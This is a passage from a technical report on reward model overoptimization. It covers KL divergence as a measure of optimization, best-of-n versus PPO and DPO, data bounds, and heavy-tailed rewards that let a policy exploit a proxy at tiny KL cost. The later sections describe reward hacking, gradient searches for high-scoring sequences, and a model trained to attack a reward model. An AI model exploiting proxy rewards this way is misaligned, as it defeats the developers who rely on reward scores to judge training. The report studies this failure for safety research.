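Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds β·d·log k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times as much.

The assumption about distances comes from single runs, where KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew steadily. But a new reward model may push the policy in a new direction, and the total distance is then less than the sum of the rounds' distances, as in Schulman's example with normal distributions. Four rounds of length 2 take the policy to d = 8 if they all point the same way, but only to d = 4 if each is at right angles to the others.

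The distances of successive rounds add up only in special cases, and with language models the total can exceed the sum as well as fall short of it. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy. One round of optimization raises it to 5%, and a second raises it to 100%. The first round has a KL of 0.15 nats (d = 0.38) and the second has a KL of 3.00 nats (d = 1.73). The two distances sum to 2.12, but the final policy has a KL of 6.91 nats from the reference policy, which is a d of 2.63.

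The predicted benefit of using k rounds can't grow indefinitely either, because per unit of distance it grows with log k, while the sub-Gaussian limit stays at √2·σ. The prediction must therefore fail once each round is shorter than exp[(α − √2·σ)/β], the same distance below which the formula fails in a single run. Gao and colleagues expected a maximum number of rounds of this kind and left its value to further research.

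### The same curve without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with seven penalty coefficients to produce different KL divergences. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. The share of comparisons in which it preferred the model's summary was used in place of gold reward.

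For all three algorithms, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger models under the same penalties and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Under IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted d(α − β·log d), the reinforcement learning formula, to these win rates. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the improvement seems to come from the square root rather than the logarithm. The two curves in d are hard to tell apart with these data, since a win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. As written, the formula also gives zero at d = 0, whereas an unoptimized model already wins some comparisons.

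The hump also appeared when win rates were plotted against an approximation to the square root of the reverse KL divergence, which takes the reference policy as its first argument. We would expect this from the argument about small changes, because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policies are close.

### How much preference data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their proxies barely beat chance, and beyond that more data helped. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule for the achievable gain, which they say grows roughly as

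√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget.

In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer learns about rewards only through M comparisons, whose pairs are fixed without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. Whatever the algorithm, the gain is at most

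σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit σ√(2K) comes from the same proof as before. The other limit comes from counting the responses the developer has compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so a policy can at best pick the highest of those 2pM rewards. The highest of 2pM normal draws averages at most √(2·log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean, so comparisons work much like samples in best-of-n.

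Aouad and colleagues show that the rule is attainable by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. This takes at most M comparisons and ranks all the responses, so the policy can pick the best relevant one. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit when M and K are large. They prove the same rate of growth for noisy labels, with a constant that depends on the noise.

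Neither limit makes gold reward fall. In the construction that attains the rule, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a larger budget is wasted but does no harm. Letting the budget outgrow log M is dangerous because real reward models have errors that the theory leaves out.

Their experiments test the dependence on M. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they varied the sample count N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with exponential tilting of the same sampled responses, and with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones.

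They then fitted a + b·f(M) to ten proxies in each setting, with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of variation in peak reward that the fit accounts for, for seven of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noiseless | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
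| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The other three settings all used noiseless labels. In these, √log M reached 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-N. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% therefore covers only the noiseless settings.

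These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest proxy in any setting. The two functions are too similar over this range. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 40%, and a straight line in log M matches √log M to within about 2% of that increase. A clear test would need a far wider range of M.

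The larger datasets also contain more prompts. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also checked whether gold rewards were normally distributed on four of the test prompts. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22), so the rule fits some data that violate its assumptions. The researchers did not test the rule with human preferences or policy training. Tilting calculates what an idealized reinforcement learning run would do with the sampled responses, without changing any model's weights.

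## Whether equal KL means equal optimization across methods

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold reward by a given amount, and also far more before the gold reward began to fall. Correcting the best-of-n KL formula for repeats and ties would widen this gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this pattern as general, with PPO ending much further from its starting point than best-of-n.

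Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the policy from the previous step. They conclude that KL works well for tracking a single optimizer but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization done by two different optimizers.

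Their two reasons are that changes unrelated to the reward add KL and that small, well-aimed changes add very little. For example, if 1% of reference responses flatter the user and training raises the share to 10%, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.14 nats. So KL can be high when there has been very little optimization, and it can be low even when users would notice the change.

### How much of the KL went into the proxy reward

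The chain rule for KL divergence separates changes that affect the proxy reward from changes that don't. Let P be the distribution of proxy rewards s under the optimized policy and P₀ the distribution under the reference policy. Then

D(π ‖ π₀) = D(P ‖ P₀) + average over s of D(π given s ‖ π₀ given s)

The first term is the divergence between the two policies' distributions of proxy reward. The second is the divergence between their distributions over responses with the same proxy reward, averaged over the optimized policy's rewards.

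The two-response example from the start of the report can show both terms. Suppose A and B each come in a formal and a casual version, which the reward model scores alike and the reference policy uses equally often. Optimization raises A from 50% to 90% and also makes the policy formal 80% of the time. The change from B to A contributes 0.368 nats, as before. The change in tone contributes 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats, about a third of the 0.561-nat total, but doesn't affect the proxy score.

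The second term is zero for best-of-n. A response's chance of winning depends only on its proxy reward, so responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference policy, as long as the code breaks ties at random. The same is true of quantilizers and exponential tilting. Mroueh's equivalent condition is that a single random rule must be able to turn rewards back into responses for both policies.

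If no two responses ever have exactly the same score, the score identifies the response, and the second term of the split is zero for every policy, even one whose tone has changed a lot. Grouping similar scores into bins fixes this, and the chain rule still holds exactly. The bins have to be narrow near the top of the score range. With twenty equally likely bins, the first term can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats, but best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats, all of it from selecting on the score.

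Suppose a PPO run ends 50 nats from the reference policy. If the proxy rewards of reference responses are normally distributed, and the run raises the mean reward by 3 standard deviations without otherwise changing the distribution, the first term is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats. The other 45.5 nats come from changes among responses that the proxy scores alike. If the distribution also shrank to 0.3 times its original width, the first term would be 5.2 nats, and the remainder would still be about 45 nats.

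A few changes unrelated to the score can add 45 nats of KL divergence. Opening every response with a phrase the reference policy uses once in a thousand responses adds 6.9 nats, so seven such changes, if unrelated to each other, add 48 nats.

### Optimizers that waste no KL

KL would be a fair common unit if every optimizer achieved the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that, for a given KL budget, exactly one policy maximizes the average reward, and it is an exponential tilting of the reference policy. They also prove that any other policy within the budget whose average reward is ε lower has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from this optimum, where β is the penalty coefficient that would produce the optimum. Two optimizers that were both close to optimal at the same KL would therefore produce nearly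 the same policy.

The same proof gives the amount by which a policy's KL from the reference exceeds the minimum needed for its average reward. That excess is the policy's KL from the tilted policy with the same average reward, and the minimum is the tilted policy's own KL from the reference. An ideal optimizer could have matched the gain of the PPO run above at 4.5 nats, so the run's policy is 45.5 nats from the one that optimizer would have found.

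Best-of-n comes close to this ideal, achieving more than 90% of the possible gain when rewards are normally distributed (see the previous section). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) instead measures success by win rate, the chance that a response beats a random one from the reference policy. Win rate depends only on ranks, so the paper's result holds for any continuous reward. Best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time. The optimal policy for win rate multiplies each response's probability by e^(cu), where u is its rank and c depends on the KL budget.

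The gap in win rate between best-of-n and the optimal policy with the same KL is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. At n = 8 the figures are 88.9% and 89.0%. The small gap is less informative at high KL, because win rates approach 100%. Best-of-64 already wins 98.5% of the time at 3.17 nats, so no optimizer could beat that rate by more than 1.5 points, whatever its KL budget.

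Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that best-of-n and tilting coincide exactly if the rewards have a maximum and the responses' shortfalls from it follow an exponential distribution. The reward is then a linear function of log u, where u is the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), which is what tilting by (n−1)·log u does. So for any continuous reward, best-of-n achieves the highest average log u possible at its KL divergence. How close it comes to optimizing the reward itself depends on how closely that reward resembles a linear function of log u.

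Some results for long responses hold regardless of the shape of the reward distribution, but they need strong assumptions about the model. Yang and colleagues assume that it draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If the KL budget grows in proportion to response length and n equals e^budget, the rewards of best-of-n and the optimal policy are then asymptotically equal. In their example, with ten-token responses and a three-token vocabulary, best-of-3 already produces token frequencies very close to the optimal ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on the preceding ones. They prove that the divergence per token between the two policies becomes negligible, though the total divergence may still grow as responses get longer.

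Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards, but it is too loose to be useful here. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1 and the budget is 3 nats, the bound on the divergence between the two policies is more than 10²⁴ nats. Better evidence comes from best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of responses instead of a fixed n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that best-of-Poisson's KL exceeds that of the optimal tilted policy by at most 0.007 nats. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also approximates best-of-n by tilting, with the temperature determined by n, but only under assumptions it calls strong.

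KL is a better common unit than sample count for comparing methods of this kind. Beirami and colleagues note that applying best-of-n block by block can give similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth of the samples that ordinary best-of-n needs. If n were the unit, the two versions would seem to differ tenfold in optimization pressure.

Beirami and colleagues also describe the customary practice of comparing alignment methods by plotting reward against KL. Researchers do this because they want the model to keep its existing abilities, and a small KL suggests that it has. A method that uses 50 nats for a gain available at 4.5 does badly on this comparison, and the part of the KL that didn't help raise the reward should still count against it. The same plot becomes misleading when someone reads it as an overoptimization curve and takes 50 nats as a sign that the proxy was under heavy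 pressure.

### Trained policies

All these results concern optimizers that can choose any probability distribution over responses. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, treat a KL budget as the limit on optimization pressure, but they assume a policy that maximizes the proxy exactly within that budget. PPO instead takes noisy gradient steps on weights that every response shares, so a step that makes one good response more likely also changes the probabilities of other responses, on this prompt and on others.

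Gui and colleagues showed that policies trained on objectives with a shared optimum can still end up far apart. To get a model that imitates best-of-8 without drawing eight samples, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for dialogue and for summarization. One training objective imitated the winning responses, another used pairs of the best and worst of the eight responses, and a third combined the two. With unlimited data, each objective has best-of-n as an optimum.

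Imitating the winners improved the model only marginally. Training on pairs was far more efficient, but it tended to make very long responses more likely. Combining the two came closest to best-of-n. In some settings, standard DPO and IPO runs that matched its win rate nearly doubled the average response length, and the estimated KL did not reflect these differences. Gui and colleagues suspect that estimation error is part of the problem, but they also point out that policies with the same KL can behave very differently.

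Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, compared trained policies with the ideal more directly. They used PPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to choose the next step in two small tasks, one with 8 possible states and one with 12. With so few options, they could count how often the model made each choice and compare the counts with the exact tilted distribution. The trained policies resembled ideal policies with a penalty coefficient 3.04 times the nominal one in one task and 3.45 times in the other. For small changes in the policy, tripling the coefficient cuts the gain in reward to a third and the KL to a ninth.

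The resemblance was also imperfect. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in the probabilities was 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. Song and Zhu treated all wordings that lead to the same next step as one outcome, so their comparison excludes drift in wording, which a KL measured on whole responses would include.

Some optimizers can't reach the ideal policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares several optimizers on the same proxies in a small constructed example. The reference policy has a true reward of 0.31. Under a proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs, tilting first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 when the optimization is strong. A restricted optimizer, which can only adjust a bounded parameter, as a user might adjust a prompt, ends at 0.60. It ends higher than strong tilting here because its restriction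 keeps it from putting much probability on the rare outputs.

Under a second proxy, whose largest error is on an output that was already common, the restricted optimizer ends with a true reward of about 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. So a restricted optimizer is not always safer. Its safety depends on which errors it can reach, which a KL value does not show. The paper warns that such gaps can also reflect where one stops each optimizer.

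Even closely related methods can reach different win rates at equal KL. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without a correction that discourages long summaries. The corrected version had lower win rates at low KL, and its curve of win rate against KL had a different shape, though both versions still overoptimized.

### Translating KL into sample counts

One could try to compare optimizers in a common unit by converting KL into a number of samples. The conversion relies on importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution using samples from another. Here, that means drawing responses from the reference policy and weighting each by its density ratio, so that the weighted average of gold reward, for example, estimates the optimized policy's average.

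Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this takes roughly e^KL samples. The reason is that a typical response of the optimized policy is about e^KL times rarer under the reference policy, so a much smaller sample will probably contain nothing like it. Write L for the KL divergence, ρ for the density ratio and f for the quantity to be averaged. With e^(L+t) samples, the expected error is at most

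‖f‖ · { e^(−t/4) + 2·√Pr[log ρ > L + t/2] }

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square of f and the probability refers to responses from the optimized policy. With only e^(L−t) samples, the weights themselves, which ought to average 1, will probably average much less.

Both halves of the theorem require log ρ to stay close to its average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full result is more precise than the single threshold of e^KL that people usually quote. If log ρ follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is √(2L), which is 10 nats for a 50-nat policy. The threshold is then e^50, give or take a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The guaranteed accuracy also improves slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the theorem to derive an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so a tenfold improvement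 takes 10,000 times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that their bounds may not be tight.

A different threshold applies to rare behaviour. If one in a thousand of the optimized policy's responses does serious damage, and those responses have typical density ratios, estimating that rate to within, say, 10% of its value takes about a thousand times e^KL samples.

The best-of-n formula can also convert KL to a sample count. Setting log n − (n−1)/n equal to 50 gives n = e^51. Another approach is to calculate how many samples best-of-n would need to match the policy's proxy reward. For the PPO run above, which gained 3 standard deviations, the answers are as follows.

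| What the samples have to match | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| The whole policy, by importance sampling | about e^50, or 5 × 10²¹ |
| The KL divergence, by best-of-n | about e^51, or 1.4 × 10²² |
| The average proxy reward, by best-of-n | about 440 |

The last figure differs from the others by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. Imitating the policy takes e^50 samples because the imitation has to reproduce everything about the policy, including its stylistic habits. Best-of-n with e^51 samples selects on reward alone. If the rewards stayed normal that far into the tail, it would select responses about 9.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3 for the PPO run.

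The figure e^51 also doesn't measure the optimizer's work. Suppose 22 unrelated habits each appear in a tenth of reference responses. Only one response in 10²² has all of them, so a policy that always shows all 22 is about 51 nats from the reference. PPO can learn the habits one at a time, from ordinary numbers of samples, without drawing a reference response that has all 22.

A policy can have a large KL divergence from the reference model without optimizing any reward. If every token in a 100-token response is the reference model's most likely choice, with a probability of 0.6, the model gives that exact response with a probability of about e^−51. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives it every time, so its KL divergence from the reference model is about 51 nats. By the sample-count conversion, changing this one sampling setting would equal taking the best of about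 10²² draws.

The theorem is still useful for judging whether an existing pool of reference responses can stand in for an optimized policy. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a diagnostic for this. It rescales the weights of the N responses to sum to 1, computes their KL divergence from equal weights, and divides N by the exponential of that divergence to get an effective sample size between 1 and N. If a pool of 10,000 responses has an effective size of 3, the estimate depends on a handful of them. A high value is less conclusive when the pool is far smaller than e^KL, because the responses that should carry the most weight may be missing from it.

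### Proxy reward as the horizontal axis

The obvious alternative to KL is the proxy reward, since every one of these methods is meant to increase it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than they had on a KL axis. Still, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, so it needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later it reached a higher peak gold reward.

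The chain rule helps interpret these differences. Best-of-n and exponential tilting both keep the reference policy's mix of responses at each proxy score, so the average gold reward at each score doesn't change. If PPO behaved like tilting, its curve should therefore nearly match best-of-n's. A difference suggests that PPO changed which responses it gives at a particular score, at first for the worse and later for the better. It could also mean that PPO spread its scores differently over responses or prompts, since an average hides the spread. Gao and colleagues don't say which.

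The spread of proxy rewards matters when the proxy fails only at high scores. Suppose the gold reward rises with the proxy reward up to a score of 2 and collapses beyond it. A policy whose responses all score 1.5 avoids the collapse, while one that scores 0 half the time and 3 the other half has the same average but gets a low gold reward on the responses that score 3. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) objects to comparing mean rewards because the mean misses discrepancies in the high-reward tail, where they affect training most. It instead compares whole reward distributions every 300 training steps, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.

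Proxy reward also has a different scale for each reward model. This is harmless when both optimizers use the same proxy, as in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, but comparing different proxies requires a common scale. Gao and colleagues centred each proxy's scores on the reference policy and rescaled them so that score differences matched the gold model's preferences as well as possible on held-out data. After this calibration, a difference of 1 means the gold model should prefer the higher-scoring response with a probability of about 73%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* likewise standardizes reward functions, so that two of them count as equal if they rank policies in the same order.

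After calibration, the axis measures predicted improvement rather than optimization pressure. Suppose that rewards are normal and that each calibrated proxy equals the expected gold reward given what the proxy can detect. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the gold reward predicts a gain of one gold standard deviation after a shift of 1.11 of its own standard deviations, which takes at least 0.62 nats. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 varies much less, so the same predicted gain requires a shift of two of its standard deviations, which takes at least 2 nats. The two policies would sit at the same point on the axis even though the second involved about three times as much pressure in nats. The calibration is also based on responses similar to those of the reference policy, so it may no longer hold after heavy optimization.

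Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO have no separate proxy to plot. The policy defines an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the density ratio. Its average over the policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, so plotting that average on the horizontal axis only rescales the KL axis. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of responses had little or no relation to win rates under DPO and SLiC.

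Where a proxy does exist, one can convert its gain into nats and avoid the problem of scale. Let G be the rise in average proxy reward on a prompt, r the proxy reward of a reference response and r̄ its average. The smallest KL divergence that could produce the gain is

K_min = max over t > 0 of { t·G − log average[exp(t·(r − r̄))] }

where the average is over reference responses. This is the bound from the previous section, solved for K. With normal rewards it equals half the square of the gain in standard deviations, so it is 4.5 nats for the 50-nat PPO run. For best-of-440, which achieves the same gain, it is also 4.5 nats, while the formula for best-of-n gives 5.1. On this axis the two optimizers share a point, and the ratio of K_min to the measured KL shows how much of the movement served the proxy (9% for PPO and 88% for best-of-n).

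As with bits of selection, a pool of 1,000 reference responses per prompt limits K_min to 6.9 nats, and the estimate becomes unreliable well below that limit because it depends on the few highest scores. If the policy's average exceeds the best score in the pool, the formula has no finite answer. This will often happen when developers train far beyond the reference policy.

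## How a small KL divergence can hide a large exploit

Most of the KL divergence in the previous section's 50-nat PPO run came from changes that did not affect the proxy reward. Conversely, a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios over the policy's outputs. A response that the policy gives once in ten thousand times adds little to that average, even if it has become billions of times as likely, but it can dominate the average reward if its reward is large enough.

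Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can have a large average proxy reward and a small KL divergence from the reference policy whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. A reward X is heavy-tailed if the probability P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. For any such reward with a finite average, some policy has an average proxy reward above a million and a KL divergence below a millionth of a nat. The same holds for any higher reward and any smaller positive divergence.

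### Moving a little probability a long way

The proof constructs the policy from a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. The policy raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t and scales down the probabilities of all other responses so that the total stays at 1. The responses above t then contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the average reward, whatever t is.

The formula for pass/fail rewards gives the KL divergence if we count a reward above t as a pass. For large t, the divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

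For example, let the reward X satisfy P(X > x) = x^(−3) for all x above 1. The average reward is 1.5, and rewards above t average 1.5t. The table shows the construction with c = 10.

| t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | KL, in nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 16.5 |
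| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 16.5 |

At t = 1,000, one response in a hundred comes from a group of responses that has become ten million times as likely. At t = 100,000, only one in ten thousand comes from the upweighted group, and the KL divergence is about 60 times smaller, but the average reward is still 16.5. A larger c raises the average reward. With c at a million and t at a billion, it is 1.5 million, and the KL divergence is 0.054 nats. If the reward instead followed an exponential distribution with the same starting average of 1.5, a policy would need a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats to reach an average of 16.5.

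Kwa and colleagues also show that a language model can represent such a policy. Because each token is added to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text, one can reweight whole responses according to their reward and then calculate the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the policy and the original model equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. K_min, the smallest KL divergence that could produce a given gain, is also uninformative here, because for a heavy-tailed reward it is zero however large the gain.

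The theorem concerns the proxy reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't improve much at a small KL divergence, so almost all of the proxy's gain must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no better than under the reference policy, catastrophic Goodhart.

The average true reward can't fall much at such a small KL divergence either, so the word "catastrophic" can mislead. If true reward is normally distributed, 0.0024 nats can move its average by at most 0.07 standard deviations in either direction. An overoptimization curve would show the proxy reward rising steeply at the left edge of the plot while the gold reward hardly moves. The rare responses may still be harmful, and the average gold reward may not reflect that harm.

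A limit on KL also allows policies outside this family. Kwa and colleagues expect a policy with a fixed KL budget to lose whatever true improvement it had, and they give an informal argument. In it, a model can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use more KL, so the model must reduce either quality or the frequency of exploits to stay within the budget. Once the average proxy reward is very large, the model gives up quality, because that barely lowers the reward, while exploiting less often would lower it a lot.

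### What light tails guarantee

With a light-tailed proxy reward, a finite KL budget allows only a finite gain in that reward, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. That rules out the construction above, but it doesn't ensure that the true reward improves too.

For that, Kwa and colleagues need a further assumption. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X, and assume that V and X are independent and light-tailed and that V has no upper limit. As the penalty coefficient β falls towards zero, the average true reward of the optimal policy then grows without limit. Exponential tilting explains why. The factor exp[(V + X)/β] splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so when V and X are independent, the tilted policy treats V exactly as if it were the only reward. (The optimal policy exists for every β only if the tails are thinner than any exponential,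 as normal tails are. With exponential tails, the objective becomes infinite below some β.)

Independence is the doubtful assumption. A weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every level of true reward, is not enough. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, because the error can reach them far more easily than V can. However high one sets the threshold for the proxy reward, the average V of the responses above it can't grow past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. But a high threshold still favours the better responses within that range, so the limit is 1.)

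The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed, and in their theory, light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward would not make true reward fall. Yet Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward were dependent in that case, for instance because the features that inflate a reward model's score also make responses worse. They allow for other explanations, including heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

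### Selecting on a high proxy reward

The failure might come from using KL as the unit, and counting bits of selection instead might avoid it. Kwa and colleagues test this idea by conditioning on a high proxy reward, which means keeping only the reference model's responses that score above a threshold.

They prove that the average true reward still returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, provided that the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. (The proof requires subexponentiality, a slightly stronger property than heavy tails.) A very high total then most likely comes from an extreme error plus an ordinary true reward, rather than from two fairly high values. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

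The table shows this calculation for a standard normal true reward and an independent error with the x^(−3) tail described above. The last column keeps the same share of responses but uses a normal error with the same mean and variance.

| Proxy threshold | Share of reference responses above it | Bits | True reward, heavy-tailed error | True reward, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 3.4 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
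| 10 | 0.11% | 9.9 | 0.31 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 19.9 | 0.03 | 3.74 |

At 3.4 bits, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. At 19.9 bits, selection produces almost no gain with the heavy-tailed error, but a gain of 3.74 standard deviations with the normal error. In both cases the number of bits correctly measures how strongly one selected on the proxy, but the result depends on the errors.

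Results for best-of-n are similar. Kwa and colleagues drew true rewards and errors from several distributions and kept the sample with the highest sum of the two out of n, for n up to 65,536. They repeated this 100 times for each n. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. They also tested six combinations with heavy-tailed errors, drawn from a lognormal or a Student t distribution. In five of these, the true reward began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is too heavy for a finite mean, the true reward never rose noticeably above zero.

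### How heavy are the tails of reward models?

Whether a small KL divergence can hide a large exploit of a given proxy depends on the tail of the proxy's score distribution. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat, each starting with five random tokens and running to at most 133 tokens.

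They judged the tails with Q–Q plots and the Hill estimator. A Q–Q plot shows the sorted rewards against the values expected from a chosen distribution. The points form a straight line if the distribution fits, and bend upwards at the top if the real tail is heavier. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls as x^(−a), the result settles near 1/a over a range of k, so the tail in the example above would give about 0.33.

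The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's rewards for text written by Llama. The Hill estimator did not converge on Llama's text, so there was no sign of a power-law tail. Starling's rewards for random tokens were less clear, because they had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimator was near 0.20 for the largest values but fluctuated for smaller ones. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's text, since nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy.

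Later work on newer reward models found similar results. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used a small Llama model to complete partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, generating 5,000 completions of each, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the score distribution for each partial solution was irregular, but its upper tail closely matched that of a normal distribution.

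A sample of 5,000 or 30,000 provides little information about events rarer than one in 5,000 or one in 30,000, and the exploit at t = 1,000 has a reference probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-reward sequences directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens step by step to raise a score and was developed to find prompts that break a model's safety training. The best sequence it found received a reward of 2.24 from Starling but had a log-probability of −1,340 nats under Llama.

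A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. (The paper's printed subtraction gives 0.019, but its stated result fits a base reward of −0.33 instead of 0.33.) Spending the same 13.35 nats on conditioning would restrict the policy to the best 1.6 responses in a million, which would raise the reward far more. The search covered a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so better exploits may exist.

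Deliberately attacking a reward model can also produce heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a Skywork-Reward-V2 model by sending it token sequences without first converting them to text. Even with a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. The score from a separate reward model, used as the gold reward, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference.

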